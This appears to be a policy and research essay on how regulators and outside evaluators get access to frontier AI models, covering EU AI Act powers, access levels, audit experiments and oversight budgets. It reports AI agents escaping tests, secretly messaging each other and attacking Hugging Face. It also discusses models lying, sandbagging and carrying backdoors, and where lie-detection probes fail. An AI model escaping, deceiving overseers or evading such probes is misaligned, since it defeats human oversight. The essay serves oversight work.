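A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union can't lawfully turn away the regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators and could have refused them. The EU's AI Act covers models that can do many kinds of task and adds duties for the most capable ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

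### The power to test a model

The official text of *Article 92*, published by the European Commission, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It can check whether a company is obeying the Act if the company's documents don't settle the question. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Office therefore has to request more documents before it can demand access to a model to check compliance, but it can begin testing without that step if it suspects a systemic risk, such as a model that could help a novice make a pathogen.

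Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The request for access must then state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. In force since 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it allows the Commission to demand

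- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it;
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

The company also has to remove technical constraints that would seriously hamper the evaluation, which would presumably rule out the kind of safeguard that sent evaluators' questions about Fable 5 to a weaker model. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the service. On paper, it can get deeper access to a model than METR or Apollo Research could under the terms they made public in 2026. But the list concerns the model and the machines it runs on, and doesn't mention interviews with staff, which METR used at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

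The Commission can also order the company to switch off logs that would record the Commission's testing, when the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. This keeps the developer from seeing the test questions and training on them. Private evaluators can't require this. But developers also use logs to detect when somebody is copying their weights. If the Commission demanded the weights and an end to logging in the same decision, protecting the model from theft would depend on the Commission's own security.

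The Commission can have outside experts do the testing on its behalf. It can choose them from the scientific panel, from a standing list compiled after an open call, or through public procurement. To judge their independence, it has to consider any ownership or staff they share with a developer, any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission will have to closely examine many of the people who know this work best, because METR, Apollo, Transluce and SecureBio all had arrangements with OpenAI or Anthropic in autumn 2026. The company being tested can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

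WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years to impose the fine. A formal step, such as a request for access, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

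A developer may worry more about interim measures than about fines. If the Commission finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the European market before opening proceedings. The developer would lose sales immediately, whereas a fine might come years after it had replaced the model.

### What the Commission has done since August

By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used its power to evaluate a model. A Commission spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies.

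The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked developers about security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says instead that the 30 companies were answering questions about safety and security, so it's unclear how many developers had to explain their use of outside evaluators.

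On 6 November, the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

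Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed an incident, which supports her last point. A duty to report incidents covers only those the company has noticed. A power to inspect records is more useful for finding the others than a power to demand a report.

Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The outcome may depend on how the Act treats research, because it exempts some research activities and the agents escaped during internal tests. The sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission may find it hard to examine models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

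European officials got to test some models in 2026, but through negotiation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic to* reports that, before the new powers applied, OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without a result. When reporters asked how the Commission would keep such a model secure, its spokesperson gave no specifics.

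In late May, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then argued for months over how much access ENISA would get, and White House restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not receive Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* reports that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

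The Commission's new powers had applied for more than a month when the argument over Mythos 5 ended, and may have helped to end it. They would have been less useful for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic hadn't put on the EU market.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Commission can't test every model itself, so evaluators appointed by the developers will probably do most of the outside testing in Europe. The rules for these evaluators are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but other companies still have to comply in some other way. According to Arab48, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed. Meta announced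 in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signatories to the Code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, along with enough information, time and other resources. According to Charnock and colleagues, the information can include the system prompt, the training data, earlier test results and the document that sets out how the model should behave. Evaluators must also be able to check whether the safeguards withstand attacks. After release, signatories must let some evaluators use the versions with the fewest safeguards and read the chains of thought.

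The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. This is its most useful term for an evaluator because it is easy to check, whereas a company and an evaluator could argue at length about whether access was "appropriate".

A signatory does not need an outside evaluator if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It also does not need one if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

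The exemption for companies that search for a suitable external evaluator and fail to find one could become important. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and several of them now have staff occupied with work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Commission is still deciding what qualifications and independence an external evaluator needs. Until it does, it will be hard to prove that a company was wrong to reject every applicant.

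### Three readings of "appropriate"

The Code allows three standards of appropriate access. "Best practice" means what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" covers methods beyond that. None of the three specifies whether a company should switch off its classifiers or share token probabilities.

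Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap by matching each standard to one of their three access levels, AL1 to AL3. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's. They also warn that following best practice or the state of the art isn't necessarily enough to comply with the Code.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
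| Model access | Black-box, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chains of thought and control over classifiers | AL1 plus token probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning and the classifiers' responses | AL2 plus all activations and gradients, custom training and direct access to classifiers |
| Training data | Dangerous topics included, topics and sources left out | Same as AL1 | Breakdown of the datasets and how the company selected them |
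| How the model runs | System prompt, tools and permissions | AL1 plus tool configurations and sampling parameters | AL2 plus the design of the agent's scaffold |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance figures | Same as AL1 | AL2 plus filter thresholds, safety training data and staff access rules |
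| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. At AL1, they can question a helpful-only version, have a virologist grade the answers and read the reasoning behind the bad ones. At AL2, they can also fine-tune the model on biology problems to see whether its first answers understated its abilities. At AL3, they can build a probe to look for deliberate underperformance, and read the transcripts of the developer's own tests to see whether the developer missed anything.

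Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly offer AL2 now, since ordinary technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the added risk. This seems right for token probabilities on a fixed list of answers. Fine-tuning needs more care because an evaluator can use it to remove a model's refusals. But AL1 already includes a helpful-only version of the model, so a developer that meets AL1 has accepted much of that risk.

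The levels have a weakness that comes from the Code. Charnock and colleagues defined best practice and state of the art partly by the access companies had publicly granted by January 2026. If every developer grants little access, the standard stays low and no single company looks bad. The standard can also rise quickly. If Goodfire's work on model internals at OpenAI goes well, other developers will find it harder to describe this kind of access as experimental.

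A single access level can also be misleading, because companies may offer different levels for the model, the information and the time. Based on the published terms, METR's October access at Anthropic might reach AL3 for information but only AL1 for the model. Developers should state the level for each.

The AEF-1 standard, from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Under the standard, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access they need therefore depends on what they are evaluating. An evaluator doesn't need gradients to grade a model's answers about viruses, but one who wants to rule out sandbagging could argue that AEF-1 entitles them to activations.

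AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators see system prompts, details of training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and that they be able to fine-tune a model if customers can. AL1 doesn't include fine-tuning, so a company that sells fine-tuning could meet AL1 and still fall short of AEF-1.

The drawback of AEF-1 is that somebody has to decide what is sufficient. A developer a week from launch will tend to think an evaluator needs less than the evaluator thinks it needs. The AL tables leave less room for argument, but they could require a company to provide things a particular test doesn't need. A regulator could combine the two by using AL1 as a floor and adding to it when the evaluator can name a question that can't be answered with AL1 access.

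### American rules

California's SB 53 mostly requires reports. Large developers must publish their safety plans and, when they release a new frontier model, say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law gives evaluators no right of access to models, and a company that involved no evaluators can comply by saying so.

SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", but the Hugging Face attack didn't count as one. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the definition covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The agents broke into another company's systems, but nobody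 was physically hurt, and the agents were taking a test at the time.

A lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers what the agents did during ExploitGym. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, except in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and ExploitGym wasn't designed to find out whether agents would secretly message each other or attack Hugging Face. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reasonably deny that it did. The result is odd, because an attack by about 700 agents on an outside company is the kind of early warning a regulator would want before anyone dies.

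A legal duty to have an audit would do more for access, because auditors need some access to do their job. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How much access auditors need depends on what the audit has to establish. Checking whether a company followed its own safety plan might require only documents and a few interviews. Checking whether a model can attack a network requires access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off. An annual audit will miss the weeks before most launches, since developers now release several models a year.

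Two other Californian bills deal more with auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI developers, with some protection from lawsuits for developers that opted in. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. In those versions, neither bill would have forced an unwilling developer to give an evaluator access. A register could still help companies that are required to hire an auditor, by giving them a list of candidates and some assurance about their conduct.

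Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has not become law, so it gives evaluators no access yet.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It may have helped some evaluators get access, since OpenAI cited the accord's promise of independent assessments when it announced the November agreements. But if OpenAI refuses to show Apollo a training record, Apollo can't use the accord to compel it.

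### Who would do the testing

Europe has the strongest right of access, but the AI Office has few people to use it. Virkkunen says the Office has more than 140 people, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*). The unit also has to read companies' safety plans and incident reports, answer questions about the Code and prepare any legal cases.

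If a unit of 40 people spends half its working time on testing, at 220 working days per person a year, it has 4,400 days for testing. A team of six that spends 20 business days on a model, and another 20 on preparation and writing up, uses 240 of those days, so the unit could do about 18 evaluations a year. That is a respectable number if the unit picks the riskiest models. But it couldn't also keep people inside the companies, because a team of six at each of the five signatories named above would take 30 people, or three-quarters of the unit.

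Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026). On these numbers, the EU would first have to hire many more people, competing for them with the companies it would be inspecting.

The shortage of processors is easier to work around. The Commission can demand access to the company's hosting infrastructure and specify how fast the service must run, so it doesn't have to run the model on its own servers. This should be enough for ordinary tests. The regulation has no rule on who pays if the Commission wants to spend a month fine-tuning the model, and a company could argue that this much work goes beyond "access".

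The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing a report by the German technology site Heise. These environments would let the Commission keep its questions secret without relying on companies to switch off their logs, but would also make it responsible for some very valuable files.

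The European Commission also needs tests to run, and it has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one contract for evaluating agents. Contractors can build tests faster than a new government team. But agent tests are often too easy for the next year's models, so the Commission will have to keep paying for new ones. The firms best able to write them may also work for developers.

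Martino Lena argues that access wouldn't be enough even for a well-staffed regulator. Companies decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help regulators direct scarce staff with little extra effort. If a company disclosed that it had stopped testing for sabotage after ten clean runs, the AI Office could spend its time on more runs instead of repeating those ten. The office would still need to check that the company was being honest, but only on the most important points.

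The AI Office is also considering outside embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on what access these evaluators should have, how long they should stay and when a company may redact or delay their reports. It also asks whether a regulator should grade them.

If the Office settled these questions, it could leave most of the daily work to embedded evaluators and keep its legal powers for disputes. For example, if OpenAI refused to let Apollo test a checkpoint, Apollo could tell the Office, which could consider demanding access to the model under Article 92. A developer that expected this might not refuse. The Office would need only a few people for each dispute, as long as evaluators' contracts with developers didn't prevent them from reporting refusals.

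The public might not learn much from an evaluation the Commission did itself. Its experts have to keep business secrets confidential, and the July regulation doesn't require it to publish what they find. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence from its November report. Before its first evaluation, the Commission could commit to publishing a summary of each one, including the access it demanded, the tests it ran and a description of anything it left out.

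## An experiment on trading access against data and compute

An evaluator who can't get the access they want might ask for something the developer finds easier to grant, such as more queries. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment on how well such trades work. They trained automated auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power, then compared how well the auditors performed. The results are relevant to an older argument about whether evaluators need to see inside a model.

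### The case against relying on queries

In early 2024, outside evaluators of closed models mostly had black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this was too little, because queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. They can try a thousand conversations, find no pandering and still have missed the prompt that triggers it. With access to the model's activations, they can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If good classifiers can't do it, the model probably has nothing to base the pandering on.

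Casper and colleagues also argued that white-box access makes finding failures much more efficient. Some black-box attacks on image classifiers estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and watching the output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changing each one in turn takes more than 150,000 queries. With white-box access, a single backward pass through the model gives the exact gradient. More efficient black-box methods need fewer queries but give a rougher estimate. Attackers can also use the gradients of a different, open model, which is how researchers built some of the most effective attack prompts against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

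Sarah Cen, who co-authored the new experiment, and Rohan Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice. They left open when an auditor needs more. The two papers are compatible, because the minimum access may not be enough to answer a particular question.

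In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team with only API access did not. We can't tell from this game how much the weights helped, because the successful team also had the training data.

Later evidence is less favourable to white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. They then let an AI agent investigate each model with one extra tool at a time and make ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Tools for reading or changing activations helped on only some models, and one reduced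 the success rate to 22.3%. The best tool, at 58.0%, was black-box. It used a second model to write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

More varied queries therefore helped this agent more than seeing the model's internals did. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use a tool enough or to draw the right conclusion from its output. A more skilful investigator might have learned more from the activations.

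### How the experiment works

In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, every auditor is a probe. Here this means a small neural network that receives whatever an auditor could obtain and returns a verdict, even if all it can obtain is the model's outputs. The researchers vary three resources:

- access, which starts with the outputs, then adds the model's raw scores or token probabilities, and then adds hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation) from the output end towards the input;
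- data, which is the number of queries;
- compute, which is the number of adjustable parameters in each part of the probe.

They train a probe at every combination of the three on cases where they know the right answer, and test it on cases it hasn't seen. They do this 64 times per combination with different random choices. Let $P(\ell, n, p)$ be the best audit quality they can reach with access $\ell$, $n$ queries and probe size $p$. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same quality $c$:

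$$P(\ell, n, p) = c$$

Each curve joins combinations of access and queries that give the same audit quality, much as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to more access and few queries, an auditor can trade one for the other without doing a worse job. If the curves run parallel to the data axis, extra queries don't improve the audit. The measured quality is only a lower bound, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

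When the answer is a number, Goyal and colleagues measure quality by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true value. If a probe is wrong by 0.10 on one model and by 0.06 on another, its mean absolute error is 0.08.

When the probe has to sort lies from honest replies, the experiment measures its performance by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

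Small differences near the top of this scale can matter a lot. Suppose the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor tolerates false alarms on 1% of honest replies. With an AUROC of $A$, the share of lies they catch is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - 2.33\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An AUROC of 0.90 then catches about 30% of lies, and an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72%.

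### Measuring a fairness gap

In the simplest task, the auditor estimates a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between how often it answers "yes" for one group and for another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. Each takes five numbers, one of which marks the group, and answers yes or no. To produce a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded the gap when training some classifiers and penalised it when training others. The probe learned from 1,155 of the classifiers and then estimated the gap in 253 new ones, using between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

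Data and compute mattered more than access. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the hidden layers and raw scores reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is what one would expect, because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor could estimate it by subtracting one group's average from the other's. With 50 queries per group and about half the answers "yes", the standard error is

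$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{50} + \frac{0.25}{50}} = 0.10$$

and four times as many queries would halve it. The subtraction needs no neural network, so the benefit of a larger probe may partly reflect how hard it is to teach a network this task. Some of the smallest probes had room for only one neuron in each layer when they had to take in 100 queries.

### Catching a swapped answer

The next task was to detect a developer who cheats, for example by answering a regulator's query about one loan applicant with the model's answer for another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and had the probe judge, one response at a time, whether the response belonged to the query. Each swapped response came from a similar input on which the model gave the opposite verdict with about the same confidence.

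A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no alone contains no information about the applicant who received it. Averaged over the data and compute budgets, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. When the probe could see more than the yes-or-no answers, more queries helped up to about 100 per model. Larger probes rarely helped.

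The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers swapped in the nearest input with the opposite verdict, without matching the confidence. These inputs were close to the model's borderline, so their raw scores were near zero. A probe with access to the raw score, one extra number per answer, caught nearly every swap.

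The result of 0.50 applies to answers judged one at a time. Even without seeing any internals, an auditor who compared a model's answers might notice that one applicant got a different verdict from all similar applicants. The experiment also assumes that the developer sends genuine activations for the wrong input. A developer who invented activations might be harder to catch, and an auditor would then need some assurance that the activations came from the right model.

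### Detecting lies in language models

The last task uses real language models. Goyal and colleagues took replies from a public dataset, Liars' Bench, and four open models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asks one of the models whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input includes the question and the reply but not the instructions.

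The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe can read | 100 replies | 1,000 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On average, probes using 100 replies and one hidden layer scored 0.92, while probes using 3,000 replies and no hidden layers scored 0.90, so thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. Even the 0.90 score required token probabilities, and therefore grey-box access. A purely black-box probe scored 0.86.

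The average hides large differences between the models. The next table compares a probe given one hidden layer and 100 replies with probes given token probabilities but no hidden layers.

| Model | One layer, 100 replies | No layers, 3,000 replies | Replies needed to match one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.849 | 0.883 | About 1,000 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.930 | 0.932 | About 3,000 |
| Llama 70B | 0.936 | 0.915 | More than 3,000 |
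| Qwen 72B | 0.983 | 0.884 | More than 3,000 |

An auditor of Mistral could make up for not having access to the hidden layer by using about ten times as much data, but on Qwen, 3,000 replies were far from enough. The experiment may understate the value of data, because the 3,000 replies concern only about 300 statements. Beyond the first thousand or two, the added replies were mostly about statements the probe had already been trained on, and more varied statements might have improved it more.

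Probe size made little difference. With 3,000 replies, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 on average at any level of access. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method much simpler than a neural network, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case.

The finding that one layer provides most of the benefit is useful to developers who worry about theft. Llama's layers each produce 8,192 numbers per token, but the researchers averaged these over the reply and compressed them to 256 before passing them to the probe. Logistic regression scored 0.989 on the compressed layer and 0.998 on the full one. A controlled interface could return the same kind of summary. If it always used the same compression method, someone trying to reconstruct the layer could get information about at most 256 of its 8,192 dimensions.

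The text-only scores are probably much lower than a real auditor would get. The probe receives only a compressed count of the words in the question and the reply, without their order, and can't look anything up. Anyone with an encyclopaedia could catch nearly all these lies by checking the answers. Access to a model's internals should matter more when outsiders can't check the truth, for example when a model denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

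### New kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on lies of that sort, and the probes did much worse. In one set, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a question, and the model falsely says no. In another, the model deliberately picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the third, the model misdescribes its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on these. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about 4% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

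Extra access sometimes made the probes worse. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probe scored 0.57 with token probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers, which is no better than guessing. But in detecting Qwen's false denials of knowledge, the score rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with all layers. Part of this success probably came from the wording, because honest replies in that set often said "yes". When the researchers kept only the replies that denied knowledge, the score with all layers fell to 0.62.

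More data also had mixed effects. With full access, the average score on unfamiliar lies was 0.695 after training on 100 replies, 0.701 after 300 and 0.668 after 3,000. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned details specific to the lies they trained on. The hidden layers may, for instance, carry traces of the instruction to deceive, and a probe that relies on those traces will miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

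An auditor would probably do better to collect several kinds of lie than thousands of examples of one kind. The experiment doesn't test this, because every probe was trained only on instructed deception. Until someone tests it, a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a probe could detect whether a new model was lying about its abilities.

### What the experiment means by "compute"

In this experiment, "compute" means the size of the auditor's probe, and the largest probe for detecting lies had 30,000 parameters in each part. It doesn't include the processors needed to run the target model, fine-tune it or let it work on long tasks as an agent. Reading the activations for all the replies in the main lie-detection task took 2.4 GPU-hours across the four models, which would cost about $7 at the earlier rate of $3 per GPU-hour. The experiment shows that a bigger probe adds little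 to an audit that is already very cheap. It provides no evidence on whether evaluators can do without large amounts of computing power for other work, such as the 144,000 GPU-hours needed to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model for a month.

The fairness and swapped-answer tasks also use classifiers that are much smaller and simpler than frontier models. Each classifier has 865 parameters, while Llama has 70 billion. The fairness result should still hold for larger models, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. The finding that the layer nearest the input helps expose a swapped answer is less certain to hold, because a language model has dozens of layers and its inputs are far more complicated than five numbers.

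Real auditors will also find it harder to get suitable data. The researchers trained every probe on correctly labeled examples. They could label the lies because they knew what the models had been told to do and how the models answered under neutral conditions. An auditor who suspects a model of sandbagging doesn't have 100 confirmed cases to train a probe on. They can create some by instructing the model to fail, but the probe would then have to detect lies unlike those in its training data, which was also a problem in the experiment.

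### Whether one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can substitute for one another in some audits. Ten months before the experiment came out, Charnock and colleagues had concluded that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different resources. Charnock and colleagues were discussing access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The experiment didn't vary documents or deadlines, so it can't show whether more queries would make up for lacking the system prompt or having two fewer weeks to test.

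Where their subjects overlap, both groups find that deeper access can partly make up for a shortage of data. In the lie-detection task, access to one hidden layer often helped more than thousands of extra replies. Making up for missing access with more data is much harder. It worked for Mistral with ten times the data but failed for Qwen within the range tested.

They also agree that for some questions, more data and compute can't make up for limited access. In the swapped-answer task, no number of bare verdicts raised the probe above chance. Charnock and colleagues give backdoors as an example. If a backdoor's trigger is three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 32 years. White-box access gives an evaluator a better method than guessing, though it doesn't guarantee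 that they will find the trigger.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to write the rules. Charnock and colleagues propose three increasing levels of access, AL1 to AL3, but let companies choose a different level for each aspect. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify a combination of access, data and compute for each purpose. Their results support this approach. With 3,000 replies and a small probe, text alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so an access requirement that suited one model would be wrong for the other.

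But a regulator can't draw the level curves for a closed model without first getting the deepest access on the chart. It could use curves from open models, though the gap between Mistral and Qwen makes that risky. It might be better for the developer to run the experiment on its own model, with test cases chosen by the regulator, and hand over only the scores. The regulator would then learn how much an audit loses at each level of access, but very little about the model's design.

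## Dividing a fixed oversight budget

Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors can find with different resources, but not what those resources cost. A funder with a fixed sum, such as a regulator, a charity or a joint fund, has to consider both when choosing between credits, tests before release, processors, controlled interfaces and teams inside the companies.

### The allocation problem

Suppose the funder lists the questions it wants answered and chooses an arrangement for each. It wants the problems it finds to be worth as much as possible in total:

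$$\max \sum_i v_i\,p_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i (x_i + F_i a_i) \le B$$

Here

- $B$ is the whole budget;
- $x_i$ is the amount spent on testing for question $i$;
- $p_i(x_i)$ is the chance that this testing finds the problem;
- $v_i$ is the value of finding it, reduced to allow for the chance that there is no problem;
- $F_i$ is the fixed cost of the access that the question requires, which may be zero;
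- $a_i$ is 1 if the funder pays for that access and 0 if it doesn't, in which case it can't test anything.

If there are no fixed costs and each extra dollar spent on a question yields less than the one before, the funder should divide the budget so that the last dollar spent on each funded question yields the same amount. In symbols, $v_i\,p_i'(x_i)$ should be equal across those questions. Otherwise, the funder could do better by moving a dollar from a question where it yields less to one where it yields more.

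Nobody has measured these curves for full audits of frontier models. The value of a finding is uncertain too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure we can infer much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. A funder will therefore have to guess both the curves and the value of findings, then check whether different guesses would change its decision.

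### When deep access has a fixed cost

The following example is invented. Two questions are equally valuable, so $v = 1$ for both. Spending $x$ units on testing either one finds the problem with probability

$$1 - e^{-x/20}$$

An evaluator can study the first question through an ordinary API, but the second requires deep access, which costs 60 units before any testing starts. At $10,000 per unit, for example, that would be $600,000.

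| Budget | Everything on the first question | Pay for access, split the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 140 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

The figures are the expected number of problems found. With a budget of 70 units, deep access is the worse choice because it leaves only five units for testing each question. It becomes the better choice at about 87 units and is clearly better at 100.

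A funder that adjusts its spending a little at a time would never discover that a different split is better. If it has put all 100 units into the first question, the last unit adds only 0.0003 to the expected number of problems found. But moving that unit, or even fifty units, to the second question adds nothing there. The funder has to move about 63 units at once before the total improves.

The flip also depends on guesses about the curves. If testing needed 50% more money for the same result (30 instead of 20 in the formula), the flip would come at about 99 units, and a funder with 100 units would gain almost nothing from deep access.

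Small funders can get past the threshold by pooling their money. Two funders with 50 units each can pay only for the first question if they act separately, and they can expect to find 0.99 problems between them. If they pool their money, they can buy access and expect to find 1.26. Asking more questions once access is paid for also helps. If the same 60 units opened up three questions instead of one, the funders could divide the remaining 40 units among four questions and expect to find 1.57 problems.

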